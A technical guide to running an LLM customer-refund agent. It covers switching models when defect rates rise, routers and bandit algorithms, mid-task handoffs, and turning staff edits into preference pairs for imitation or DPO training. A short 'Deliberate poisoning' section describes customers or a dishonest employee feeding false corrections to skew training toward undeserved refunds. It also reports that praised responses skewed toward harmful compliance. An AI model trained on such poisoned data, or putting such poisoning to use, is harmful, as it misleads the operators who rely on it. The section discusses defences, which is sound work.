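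## Switching models, prompts or methods when quality falls

When an alarm shows that many runs are going wrong, the operator has to change the agent or send its work elsewhere.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent retrieves out-of-date documents | Refresh the documents |
| The agent's instructions are out of date | Change the prompt |
| The operator's own latest release made things worse | Restore the earlier version |
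| The provider changed the model | Route requests to another model |
| A tool now does something unexpected | Stop the agent using it until someone has fixed it |
| Customers send a new kind of request that the agent handles badly | Hand those requests to people or a stronger model |
| The model keeps making errors that none of these remedies fixes | Retrain it |

To find the cause, the refund shop can take 20 drafts that the auditor marked as defective and rerun them, changing one thing at a time. If adding the 14-day policy to the prompt corrects 15 of them, the instructions were probably the cause. If only a different model gets them right, the cause is more likely the model. The shop should also rerun the drafts with nothing changed, because some will come out right by chance.

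Finding the cause can take days. In the meantime, the shop can limit what the agent may do or hand work to people, since both help whatever the cause is. If people took over everything, checking 1,000 drafts a day at three minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time. Handing over only the topic where the defects are takes less.

An operator can quickly restore an earlier version of an agent if they have kept the old prompt, settings and tool definitions together, but they can't bring back a rented model that the provider has replaced.

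### When a switch is worth its cost

Switching makes sense when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose the shop suspects that a change by its provider has raised the defect rate from 5% to 10%. Another model has a defect rate of 6%, and fixing each bad draft costs $2. Switching to that model would save $80 a day by preventing 40 bad drafts if the suspicion is correct, but would cost $20 a day by adding 10 bad drafts if it is wrong.

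The shop expects to need the other model for five days. It costs $10 a day more to run, and setting it up costs $150, so switching costs $200 in total. If p is the probability that the defect rate has really doubled, the shop should switch when:

400p − 100(1 − p) > 200

This means p has to be above 60%. A shop that is only 50% sure would do better to audit more drafts first. Correcting a line in the prompt costs far less than $200, so it is worth doing on weaker evidence. The threshold is also lower when the harm could be severe. If the agent might be sending customers' details to strangers, the shop should suspend it even if that is unlikely.

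### A fixed fallback with two thresholds

The simplest design has one main model and one fallback:

1. The operator chooses the fallback in advance and measures its defect rate on recent requests.
2. When the main model's defect rate rises above an upper threshold, the operator switches to the fallback.
3. While the fallback serves customers, the main model keeps drafting replies to a random sample of requests. The auditor checks these drafts, but nobody sends them.
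4. The operator returns to the main model when its defect rate falls below a lower threshold.

With a single threshold, the system can switch back and forth by chance. Suppose the main model's true defect rate stays at 8%, and the auditor checks 50 of its drafts every day. If the shop leaves the main model after a day with five or more defects and returns after a day with four or fewer, it will switch about 14 times a month. If it leaves at eight or more and returns at two or fewer, it will switch about twice a month.

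The wider gap also slows the response to a real problem. At a defect rate of 10%, only about one day in eight has eight or more defects. The CUSUM chart described earlier detects a rise from 5% to 10% in four to five days, so it is a better trigger for switching away. The shop can use an average over several days to decide when to switch back.

### How a fallback can fail

A fallback may have the same fault as the system it replaces. If the refund agent's prompt still contains the 30-day policy, a second model that reads the same prompt will make the same mistakes. Two models can also share a broken tool, outdated documents or a provider's servers.

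The fallback may also be worse than the main model on the new traffic. Suppose its defect rate is 40% on gift-card requests and 4.2% on all others. Before the holiday sale, 5% of requests concerned gift cards, and the fallback's defect rate was 6%. During the sale, 30% of requests concern gift cards, and its defect rate is 15%, while the main model's is 10%. A shop that compared the main model's 10% with the fallback's old 6% would switch to the worse model.

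Switching in response to noise is harder to recognise, because the defect count often falls afterwards anyway. Suppose the defect rate is still 5%, and the shop switches after an unlucky day with six defects in the audit. The expected count for the next day is 2.5 even if the fallback is no better. To find out whether the switch helped, the shop can leave a random share of requests with the main model and compare the defect rates of the two on the same days.

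*Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns that the damage from a bad fallback strategy can take years to appear. Amazon almost never uses fallback strategies, according to the author's 2019 announcement of the article. The article covers conventional software, but a fallback model that sits unused for months carries a similar risk. Continuously sending it a small share of requests would reveal many of its faults before the shop depends on it.

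### A router that chooses for each request

A *router* picks a model separately for each request, before any model has answered. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, describe the usual method:

1. The operator runs every candidate model on the same past requests and records each answer's score and cost.
2. The router turns each new request into an embedding.
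3. It predicts each model's score, r, and cost, c, for example by averaging the results for the 100 most similar past requests.
4. It chooses the model with the highest r − λc, where λ sets how much a dollar matters relative to quality.

For the refund shop, this is equivalent to choosing the model with the lowest expected total cost per draft. Suppose a stronger model costs $0.02 per draft and the current one costs $0.01:

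| Request | Current model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gift card | 24% × $2 + $0.01 = $0.49 | 10% × $2 + $0.02 = $0.22 |
| Anything else | 4% × $2 + $0.01 = $0.09 | 4% × $2 + $0.02 = $0.10 |

The router sends gift-card requests to the stronger model and the rest to the current one. If gift-card requests grow from 5% to 30% of the total, it sends more requests to the stronger model without needing an alarm. But its predictions are based on past results, so they can be wrong if a model changes or customers ask for something unfamiliar.

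Torti and colleagues tested routers on unfamiliar requests using RouterBench, which records the results of 11 models on seven sets of questions. They held out each set in turn and trained the routers on the other six. A router that used the 100 nearest neighbours had an average utility (score minus weighted cost) of 0.6615, compared with 0.6618 for always using the best single model. On average, 78% of a question's nearest neighbours came from one of the other sets, and results on that set were often a poor predictor of which model would do well on the question.

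Replacing the ordinary embedding with the internal activations of a small language model raised the router's utility to 0.7007, so the weakness was partly due to how the router represented requests.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, studied routers that try to pick the model least likely to give a harmful answer. They tested one on categories of request absent from its training data. In 82% to 91% of the tests, it sent every request to the one model an operator would have picked from the training data alone. The router never beat the best single model chosen with hindsight, but it roughly matched the best one chosen in advance, which is the only choice an operator can make.

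Commercial routers also performed poorly in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026), which tested six of them in 14 configurations on 800 questions, including coding, mathematics and office work. None beat a rule that chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same average cost, and the worst was 10.5 percentage points less accurate than that rule. The researchers picked those two models for their strong results, which may have given the random rule an advantage. But the routers also failed to beat a random rule limited to models available to the routers.

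Wang and colleagues found that the routers barely responded to difficulty, and traced this to the usual way of scoring routers, which rewards accuracy per dollar. The strong model improves accuracy most on moderately hard questions, because both models tend to fail the hardest ones, and it costs less when answers are short. A router can therefore score well by sending it moderately hard questions with short answers. The researchers also built a router that did send harder questions to the stronger model, but it didn't beat the random rule either, because the two well-chosen models left little room for improvement.

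Other evidence is more favourable. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of more than 8,500 models on which capable routers beat the best single model, because different models are good at different things. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) also found that its 33 models had different strengths, but several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. For the refund shop, a hand-written rule for gift cards is probably a better start than a trained router, because the shop's audits already show a large gap on that topic.

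### A bandit that learns from observed costs

A *bandit* algorithm keeps learning after launch. It is named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because the problem resembles choosing among several machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm gets a result only for the method it chose, so it has to try each method often enough to estimate its quality without sending too many requests to bad ones.

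A common solution is the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule, which gives a bonus to methods with few results. *Ballad* (2026) uses a version of it to choose which language model should write the next candidate algorithm. When the aim is to minimise cost, the operator subtracts the bonus and chooses the method with the lowest score:

score = mean cost − a√(ln(t) / N)

Here t is the number of choices so far, N is the number of times the algorithm has used this method, and a controls how much it explores. The cost can combine the price of a request with the harm from errors, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a = 0.1 and t = 425:

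| Method | Mean cost | N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 400 | 0.012 | 0.288 |
| B | 0.26 | 25 | 0.049 | 0.211 |

The algorithm chooses B, and would have done so even if B's mean cost had been 0.33, because 25 results are too few to rule out that B is really the cheaper method. If B is worse, its mean rises and its bonus shrinks, and the algorithm goes back to A.

This rule assumes that costs stay the same. Suppose instead that B's mean cost is 0.40, so the algorithm mostly uses A, and A's cost then jumps to 0.50. After 50 more uses, A's lifetime mean is:

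(400 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.50) / 450 = 0.322

A now costs more than B, but still looks cheaper because its lifetime mean includes the earlier, lower costs. That mean would reach 0.40 only after 400 uses at the new cost. The longer A has worked well, the longer this takes, just as a long healthy period delays detection by a plain e-process.

### Forgetting old results

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse two ways to make the rule forget:

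- *Sliding-window UCB* uses only the most recent choices. If the window holds the last 100 choices and all were A, half of them at the old cost, A's mean is 0.40. With a window of 50, it is 0.50.
- *Discounted UCB* multiplies the weight of every old result by a factor γ, slightly below 1, after each choice. With γ = 0.98, A's mean after 50 uses at the new cost is 0.43.

Both versions also gradually remove old uses from each method's count, N. If the algorithm stops using B, B's N shrinks and its bonus grows until the algorithm tries B again. This lets it detect when a method has improved.

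A short memory reacts quickly but gives noisy averages, while a long one keeps misleading results. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) gives formulas for the memory, where T is the total number of choices and Υ is the number of abrupt changes:

γ = 1 − √(Υ/T) / 4

window = 2√(T ln(T) / Υ)

The refund shop audits 18,250 drafts a year. If it expects four changes and the algorithm learns only from audited drafts, γ is 0.9963, which gives a memory of about 270 drafts. The window is about 423 drafts, or eight to nine days of audits. In practice, the shop won't know how many changes to expect.

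Forgetting worsens results when nothing changes, because the algorithm keeps retesting bad methods. Garivier and Moulines measure this as *regret*, the total loss compared with always choosing the best method. Over T choices, regret can grow as slowly as ln(T) if the methods' performance never changes, but they prove that any algorithm achieving this rate can have regret of at least about T/ln(T) when performance does change. With a suitable memory length, the forgetting versions keep regret near √T, which is close to the best possible. But no window length achieves the best possible rate, even with at most one change, according to *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025).

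In experiments reported in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015), the sliding window did slightly better than discounting, and both did far better than the ordinary rule. Another option is to use the full history and restart the algorithm whenever a detector such as CUSUM raises an alarm. This suits rare, abrupt changes, but a false alarm discards useful data.

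### Bandit routers under simulated drift

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tests a router of the same name that combines discounting with a limit on average spending. The test uses 1,824 benchmark questions and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Large and the much more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 608 questions, Taberner-Miller lowers Mistral's quality scores by about 18% without changing its price, to imitate a silent decline.

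Under a moderate budget, the share of questions sent to Mistral fell from 71% to 50%. The 50% share still looks high, since Llama was cheaper and normally averaged 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the degraded Mistral. When Mistral's quality returned to normal for the last 608 questions, its share rose only to 54%, and average quality across all answers reached 97.5% of its original level. After larger declines, quality did not fully recover within 608 questions.

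The spending limit was as important as the forgetting. A version with the same forgetting but no limit spent up to 5.5 times its budget after a temporary price cut for Gemini ended. ParetoBandit smooths its record of recent spending before adjusting the penalty on expensive models, so that one expensive request doesn't change the penalty too much.

The router's γ of 0.997 gives it a memory of about 333 results. It received a judge model's score for every answer, so it could replace those results quickly. The refund shop has 50 audited drafts a day, so it would need about a week to collect as many. A later section covers using staff edits, which are more plentiful, to measure cost.

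Another way to get better data is to run a random sample of requests through every approved model. In *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, Lee and Wong (2026) simulated a router that did this for 28% of requests and learned from a rolling window of the latest 700. Two abrupt changes altered the mix of tasks and the quality of the models. The router achieved 97.6% of the value of a reference policy that knew the true scores and costs, compared with 96.9% for a router frozen after its initial training. A router that kept learning from its full history also achieved 97.6%, so the improvement in this test came from continued learning rather than from discarding older requests.

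These gains are small, and all come from recorded answers or simulations. Lee and Wong write that their experiment does not establish how large the gains would be for real language models. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) notes that many routing studies test only on data similar to the training data. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) says that fixed benchmarks may not capture changing user behaviour. None of these studies measured what happened when a company switched a live agent after an alarm, so there is little basis for predicting how much an automatic switch would help.

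### Switching in the middle of a task

The designs above choose a model before it starts work. An operator who switches models during a task also has to decide which parts of the old model's work to pass to the new one.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested this in 58,000 runs on software tasks. They paired a cheap model with a stronger one from the same family, either Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The table shows what happened when the stronger model took over a task from the cheap one. Costs include the cheap model's work.

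| What the strong model did | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued with the full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Continued with the edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Started again from scratch | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

Passing on the full history, the default in coding tools, recovered only 47% of the quality gap between the two Claude models and 36% between the GPT models. Starting again gave better results for both, but it cost less for Claude and more for GPT. As with a rollback, starting again is safe only if the operator can also undo what the first model did.

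The history was more useful when the stronger model, Opus, started the task and the cheaper one, Haiku, finished it. Haiku solved 65.6% of tasks when it had Opus's history and 60.9% when it had only the edited files. An operator who moves work to a cheaper model should therefore pass on the history.

Switching can also affect ordinary conversations. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write the early replies and another write the last. On a three-turn test of following instructions, they compared each of 72 switches with conversations written entirely by the second model. Switching changed the success rate by anything from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of 13. Eighteen switches had a statistically significant effect, compared with the three or four expected by chance. Weak models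 often did better after a strong model had set a good pattern.

A model's usual test scores did not predict these effects. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying past conversations through a fallback model before relying on it, recording which model wrote each reply, and checking the first replies after a switch especially closely.

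## Recording human corrections as preference pairs

When staff at the refund shop fix a draft before sending it, the shop has two versions of the same reply. It can use them as a preference pair (two responses to the same context, with one marked as better) if it has stored enough information to work out why they made the change.

### What the record contains

Suppose a customer's $40 jacket arrives torn. The customer also paid $5 for postage, which the shop refunds on damaged goods. The agent drafts a reply that promises $40, and a member of staff changes it to $45. The record might look like this:

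| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Context, x | The prompt with the refund policy, the customer's message and photo, and the order record |
| Agent's response, y | "We will refund $40 for the torn jacket." |
| Person's version, y′ | "We will refund $45 for the torn jacket, including postage." |
| Model version | The model's name and date, its settings and the prompt version |
| Editor | Staff code 17 |
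| Time | Draft at 10:02, edit at 10:09 |
| Reason | Policy includes postage on damaged goods |

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, define the core of such a record as x, y and y′. If the person changes nothing, y′ equals y, which they call an "empty edit". To treat edits as preferences, they assume that people's edits satisfy this equation:

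q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a person given y changes it to y′, and π\* is the ideal agent. If the ideal agent would write the $45 reply nine times as often as the $40 one, people should change $40 to $45 nine times as often as they change $45 to $40.

The edited version can be better without being ideal. The staff member may correct the amount but leave a clumsy sentence. The preference for y′ over y still holds, but a model that copied y′ would copy the clumsy sentence too.

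### When the edit does not show a better response

For training, y′ has to be better than y given x alone, because x is all the model has when it responds. The jacket example meets this condition, since the policy, the photo and the postage charge were all in x, but many real edits would not meet it.

Sometimes the facts change after the agent has written its draft. If the agent writes at 10:02 that a parcel is on its way, and the courier reports it lost at 10:30, an editor at 10:40 will rightly promise a refund instead. The draft was correct when the agent wrote it. The shop can catch many such cases by checking whether the order record changed between the draft and the edit.

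The editor may also know something that was never in x. Staff who knew about the 14-day refund window would have corrected drafts that followed the 30-day policy still in the agent's prompt, but those drafts were right given x. Training on these pairs could teach the model to ignore the policy in its prompt, which would cause trouble when the policy next changes. The shop should correct the prompt and rerun the request. If the new draft is right, there is nothing to train on. If it is still wrong, the new draft and the editor's version form a valid pair under the corrected prompt.

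One edit can mix missing facts with personal taste. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its email system with a student inviting speakers to a seminar. The student makes the date format consistent and adds that an adviser recommended the speaker. The system sensibly applies the date format to the next email. If it had also learned to mention the adviser's recommendation, it might have told the next speaker something false. The system turns edits into written policies and email templates that the student can inspect, which suits a preference like the date format better than a training pair does.

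Finally, the editor may be wrong. If they add postage to a refund for an undamaged jacket, the resulting pair trains the model to break the refund policy.

The shop can test a sample of its pairs by showing x to a second person, along with both versions in random order, without saying which one is the edit. If that person can't see from x why y′ is better, the pair needs more context or shouldn't go into training.

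Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, measured how much the missing information can matter. They took conversations from LMSYS, a public collection, in which a user had complained about a chatbot's reply. They used a reward model, which predicts human preferences, to compare that reply with the chatbot's next one. The next reply won 58% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, but only 25% of the time when it was given just the original request. Part of the drop may come from wording, since the next reply was written to answer a complaint and could read oddly as a first response.

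A second comparison avoids most of that problem. GPT-4o-mini wrote one new reply using the complaint and another from the original request alone. The reply that used the complaint won only 19% of the time when it was judged on the original request, and 48% even when the judging included the complaint.

A user's complaint can also be reasonable without showing that the agent chose badly. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 16,118 complaints and corrections from sessions with programming agents. They attributed 36% to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction and 15% to an ambiguous or incomplete request. For 27%, they couldn't determine the cause from the log.

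Asking the editor for a reason helps, and asking immediately works best for identifying missing information. In about 2,000 support cases at Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues had staff note what information the model had lacked, either during the case or afterwards. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes made during the case and 63.9% of the later ones. Timing made little difference to staff's other judgements, such as which of two drafts was better, so staff can record those after replying to the customer.

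### What different reactions reveal

| Signal | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full edit | A version that the person was willing to send | Which changes fix errors and which reflect taste |
| Rejected action | The person did not want this action at this point | What the agent should have done instead |
| Takeover | When the person stopped relying on the agent | Whether the agent had made a mistake |
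| Dissatisfied follow-up | A complaint, often with a reason | What a better response would look like |
| Thumbs-down | Dislike of the response or the outcome | What was wrong, and how to fix it |
| Silence | Nobody objected | Whether anybody checked |

Only a full edit directly supplies both the better and the worse half of a preference pair. A rejected action supplies the worse half, so the shop has a pair only if the person then chooses a different action in the same situation. A thumbs-down from a customer is even weaker evidence, because the customer may dislike a correct refusal.

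A takeover doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent. People intervened when the agent made mistakes or got stuck, but also when it reached a page it couldn't operate, such as one with a captcha. Some had left out a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and noticed only when the agent chose another. Others stopped the agent in advance because they feared an error they couldn't undo.

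Users also differed in how they intervened. One group rarely intervened, and another did so often, alternating with the agent. A third intervened selectively and handed control back, while a fourth stepped in late and usually finished the task alone. The same takeover may therefore mean different things from different people, which is another reason to store the editor's code.

When a person takes over from an agent, the action the agent proposed and the person's first action can form a preference pair. The person's later actions have no agent action to pair with, unless the operator has the agent keep proposing an action at each step without carrying it out.

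Follow-up messages are plentiful. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), users of Claude Code pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. But not all follow-ups are complaints. Under the labelling instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a message is pushback if it corrects the agent, interrupts it or changes direction because of what it did. Answers to the agent's questions and information that the agent could not have had do not count. *SWE-Together* (2026) gives explicit corrections full weight and gentler nudges less.

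Language models often get these distinctions wrong. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in conversations that people had fully labelled. Only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback present. Tang and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.4 to extract complaints, but a second check by the same model still rejected 46% of them. The first pass had sometimes flagged behaviour that the developer never objected to, or blamed the agent based on files missing from the log. After the second check, human reviewers accepted 93% of a sample of 200.

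A user's follow-up doesn't contain a better response, so the operator may need a person or a model to rewrite the original reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) avoids the rewrite by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the original reply with and without the follow-up in its context, and uses the difference as the training signal.

### Why silence is weak approval

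Staff who send a draft unchanged may have checked it carefully, skimmed it or not read it at all. Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 daily drafts are bad, and staff edit 60% of the bad drafts and 10% of the good ones, the latter mostly for taste. They leave 850 drafts unedited, of which 40 are bad. An unedited draft therefore has a 4.7% chance of being bad, compared with 10% for all drafts.

If staff are busy and edit half as many drafts of each kind, 7.6% of the unedited drafts are bad, so the lack of an edit is very weak evidence that a draft is good. An edit is also limited evidence of a defect, since 90 of the 150 drafts that staff edited when they had more time were good.

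In programming, a higher acceptance rate does not always mean better code. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code with sessions in which people and the agent wrote it together. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in the first group and 55.9% in the second. But a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the first group, compared with 0.15 in the second. The tasks may have differed, but Baumann and colleagues note that a high acceptance rate could reflect less scrutiny.

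Silence after a complaint is just as ambiguous. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in the conversation for only 9% of the problems developers raised. In the rest, the developer may have accepted a fix, repaired the code alone or given up.

An unedited draft cannot form a preference pair, because both versions are identical. A method that learns from the amount of editing would nevertheless give it a perfect score. The shop should therefore record whether anyone opened the draft and for how long, and use the random audit to estimate how many unedited drafts are bad. (A later section covers the bias from which outputs people review.)

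### Finding the step that went wrong

An edit to the final reply may correct a mistake made at an earlier step. Suppose a customer has two orders, and the refund agent looks up the wrong one at step 2. It reads a total of $54 and promises that amount in its reply at step 5. A staff member changes the amount to $45.

If the shop builds the pair at step 5, the context contains a database result of $54, so training would encourage the model to write an amount that contradicts that result. The useful pair is at step 2, where x is the conversation up to that point, y is the lookup of the wrong order and y′ is the lookup of the right one.

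The shop can find this step by working backwards:

1. Identify the words or numbers that the person changed.
2. Find the tool result or earlier message that they came from.
3. Continue back to the first step where the agent had enough information to choose correctly but did not.
4. Replace that action and rerun the rest of the task several times.

If the reruns usually produce the $45 reply, step 2 was probably the cause. If they still fail, there may be a second fault. The person never wrote the corrected lookup, so the record should mark it as inferred.

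The search may have to go back a long way, as in the multi-agent failures described earlier. Tang and colleagues had their model read whole sessions because a complaint at turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction at turn 3. When nobody can identify the step, the shop can keep the run as a test case but not make a preference pair from it.

### Storing what the model actually saw

Many systems rebuild the training context from logs after the run. *Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong with KCoder, a programming agent. The software may format the conversation differently than it was during the run, leave out hidden reasoning or split the same text into different tokens. The log also contains background calls to the model, such as requests to summarise a long conversation, which can look like the agent's own decisions.

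Suppose the software had summarized the conversation about the torn jacket before the agent replied, and had left out the photo and any mention of damage. The model would have had no reason to refund the postage. A record rebuilt from the full conversation would wrongly suggest that the model ignored evidence it was never given.

In Li and colleagues' design, the training system answers the agent's requests to the model and saves the exact input and output tokens. It has a mode that turns off background calls, and it rejects requests whose origin it can't identify. If a later version of the conversation doesn't match the saved one, the system excludes the affected response from training or starts a separate branch.

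The update from verified tokens and the update from all response tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.076, which means their directions were nearly perpendicular. The update from all tokens was also 2.78 times as large. This is one measurement from one system that learned from task results, so the size of the effect may differ for human corrections. But a preference pair depends on its context in the same way. A shop that rents its model may not have access to the tokens, but it can save each complete request and response as it happens.

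### How robotics interprets interventions

Robotics researchers faced similar questions when they trained robots to imitate experts. A robot that learns only from an expert's own runs sees few examples of how to recover from a mistake, so its errors can compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the learner errs with probability ε in situations that the expert reaches, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. For ten steps and a 1% error rate, that is one mistake per run, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

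Their solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. It adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats. The bound on mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from the learner's errors without many more mistakes.

DAgger treats the expert's answer as the right action in that situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an expert who judges whether they agree with the learner and, if not, gives an alternative. The expert does this whether or not anything has gone wrong, so the closest equivalent at the refund shop is an auditor who writes the correct reply for each of the 50 randomly chosen drafts.

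Labelling every situation is awkward for a person who isn't in control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) let a human driver take over when a car seemed to be entering an unsafe situation, and the system learned from the driver's actions only during the takeover. The method assumes that the situation was unsafe whenever the driver intervened, and that the driver's recovery was correct. In simulation, it learned faster and more stably than DAgger or simple imitation, as measured by collisions and departures from the road.

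Staff who edit drafts when they notice a problem are like these drivers. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method does not suit tasks where the expert can't quickly recognise and respond to danger. A refund editor often sees only the final reply, several steps after the fault occurred. Kelly and colleagues also distinguish the full situation, which the person sees, from the learner's partial observation. The same problem arises when an editor knows something that is not in x.

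Reinforcement learning from interventions (RLIF), introduced in 2023, treats the decision to intervene as a penalty. The robot learns to avoid whatever led the person to step in, and the person's own actions need not be ideal. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) groups RLIF with methods that use people's evaluations as well as their corrective actions. RLIF suits a supervisor who can recognise a bad refund but isn't sure how to fix it. It would wrongly penalise an agent whose users take over for convenience or to solve a captcha.

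### Consent and personal data

Customers who write to the shop for a refund and staff who edit the replies have not necessarily agreed to supply training data. Baumann and colleagues used only public code projects whose developers had opted in to logging and whose licences allowed redistribution. They ran one program to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another to remove passwords and similar credentials. Like Tang and colleagues, they acknowledge that people who opt in tend to be early adopters and may not represent other users.

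Removing personal data can also erase a correction. If the agent writes "Jon" and the editor changes it to "John", replacing both with "NAME" makes the two replies identical. The shop can instead use consistent labels across x, y and y′, such as NAME-1 for the name on the order and NAME-2 for the wrong one. It can also replace editors' names with staff codes, which still let it find and delete one person's corrections.

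### Duplicates and disagreements

After the change in refund policy, staff might correct the same sentence in 50 drafts a day. After ten days, the shop would have 500 nearly identical pairs, which could outweigh rarer and more useful corrections. The shop can group them, keep a few varied examples and record how many pairs each group contained. It should also keep each group entirely in either the training or the test data, so that a retrained model can't pass the test by memorising its wording. Branches of a single run also create duplicates, and Li and colleagues train on each shared response only once.

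Editors will sometimes disagree. Two experts who labelled 100 problems for Tang and colleagues agreed 92% of the time on whether the problem had been resolved, but only 65% of the time on its cause. If the shop's editors disagree about postage, the policy may be unclear, and a manager should settle the question before either version enters the training data. If they disagree over whether to write "Hi" or "Dear", the shop can choose one style or leave out the pair.

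Discarding every disputed example may remove useful training data. Zhao and colleagues found that their document-search model learned best from a mix of examples that staff and reviewers agreed on and examples they disagreed on. The model that ranked the search results did best with only the agreed examples.

They also checked whether staff's labels matched their actions. Some staff said they preferred one reply but sent the other, or rejected a draft for its formatting and then used the same formatting. A language model filtered out 34.5% of examples before the reply-writing model was trained. Citation correctness rose from 0.112 to 0.131, while helpfulness and factual correctness did not change significantly. Such a filter needs the current policy, or it may remove corrections that staff made because the policy had changed.

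### Deliberate poisoning

Anyone whose reactions enter the training data can try to influence the agent. At the refund shop, a group of customers could praise replies that granted undeserved refunds and complain about correct refusals. A dishonest employee could do more damage, because the shop is likely to trust an employee's edits.

Liu and colleagues found a milder form of this problem without any known attempt to corrupt training. Some users praised chatbots for complying with harmful requests, and the prompts whose responses drew praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. A system that rewarded every praised response would reinforce compliance with harmful requests. This finding doesn't show how many false corrections an attacker would need to corrupt training, and none of the studies above tested a deliberate attack.

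The shop can still limit the risk by keeping customers' reactions separate from staff edits, capping the number of pairs from any one person, and requiring a second approval for corrections that increase a payment. If an auditor later finds that staff code 17 has been approving false refunds, the shop can use the editor field to remove all of that person's corrections, then retrain from a model version that predates them.

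## Training on corrections by imitation, preference and edit cost

Once the refund shop has a valid correction, it can train the model to write the edited reply, to favour that reply over the draft, or to write drafts that need less editing. In experiments, these goals have produced very different models.

### Three objectives from one edit

As before, x is the context, y is the agent's draft and y′ is the person's version. In the torn-jacket example, the agent promises $40 in y, and the person changes this to $45, "including postage", in y′. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes y in context x.

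*Imitation*, also known as supervised fine-tuning, makes the edited reply more probable. For each correction, the training program minimises:

−ln π(y′ | x)

The draft doesn't appear in this formula, so the model gets no information about what the person rejected.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses both versions. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before training, the reference model π₀. The log-ratio of a response measures how much more or less probable training has made it:

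r(y) = ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

DPO then minimises:

−ln σ(β[r(y′) − r(y)])

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Larger values of β tend to keep the model closer to the reference. An older method first trains a separate reward model on the preferences and then trains the agent against it, but DPO needs only one stage.

The third method minimises *edit cost*, which measures how much a person changed the draft. Misra and colleagues count the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn y into y′, then divide by the number of tokens in y. The jacket draft ("We will refund $40 for the torn jacket.") has 10 tokens, counting the dollar sign and the full stop. Changing 40 to 45 is one substitution, and adding a comma, "including" and "postage" is three insertions, so the edit cost is 4/10, or 0.4.

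To train on this, the shop first fits a cost model, f, that predicts the edit cost of any draft. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent writes its own drafts and learns from their predicted costs, to minimise the average of:

f(x, y) + β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The second term penalises moving away from the reference. Because f may be wrong about unfamiliar drafts, Misra and colleagues analyse a cautious version that uses the highest cost predicted by any model that fits the past data.

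Edit cost measures the size of a change, not its importance. Correcting only the refund amount would have an edit cost of 0.1, the same as replacing "torn" with "damaged".

### A DPO step in numbers

Before training, the model is identical to the reference. Both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −ln(0.5) = 0.693.

Suppose that training brings the log-ratio to +2 for the edited reply and −1 for the draft. The edited reply is now about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the draft is 0.37 times as probable. With β = 0.1:

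- margin = 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3
- σ(0.3) = 0.574
- loss = −ln σ(0.3) = 0.554

The strength of the next update from this pair is proportional to β(1 − σ(margin)), which has fallen from 0.050 to 0.043. Pairs the model has already learned therefore influence training less.

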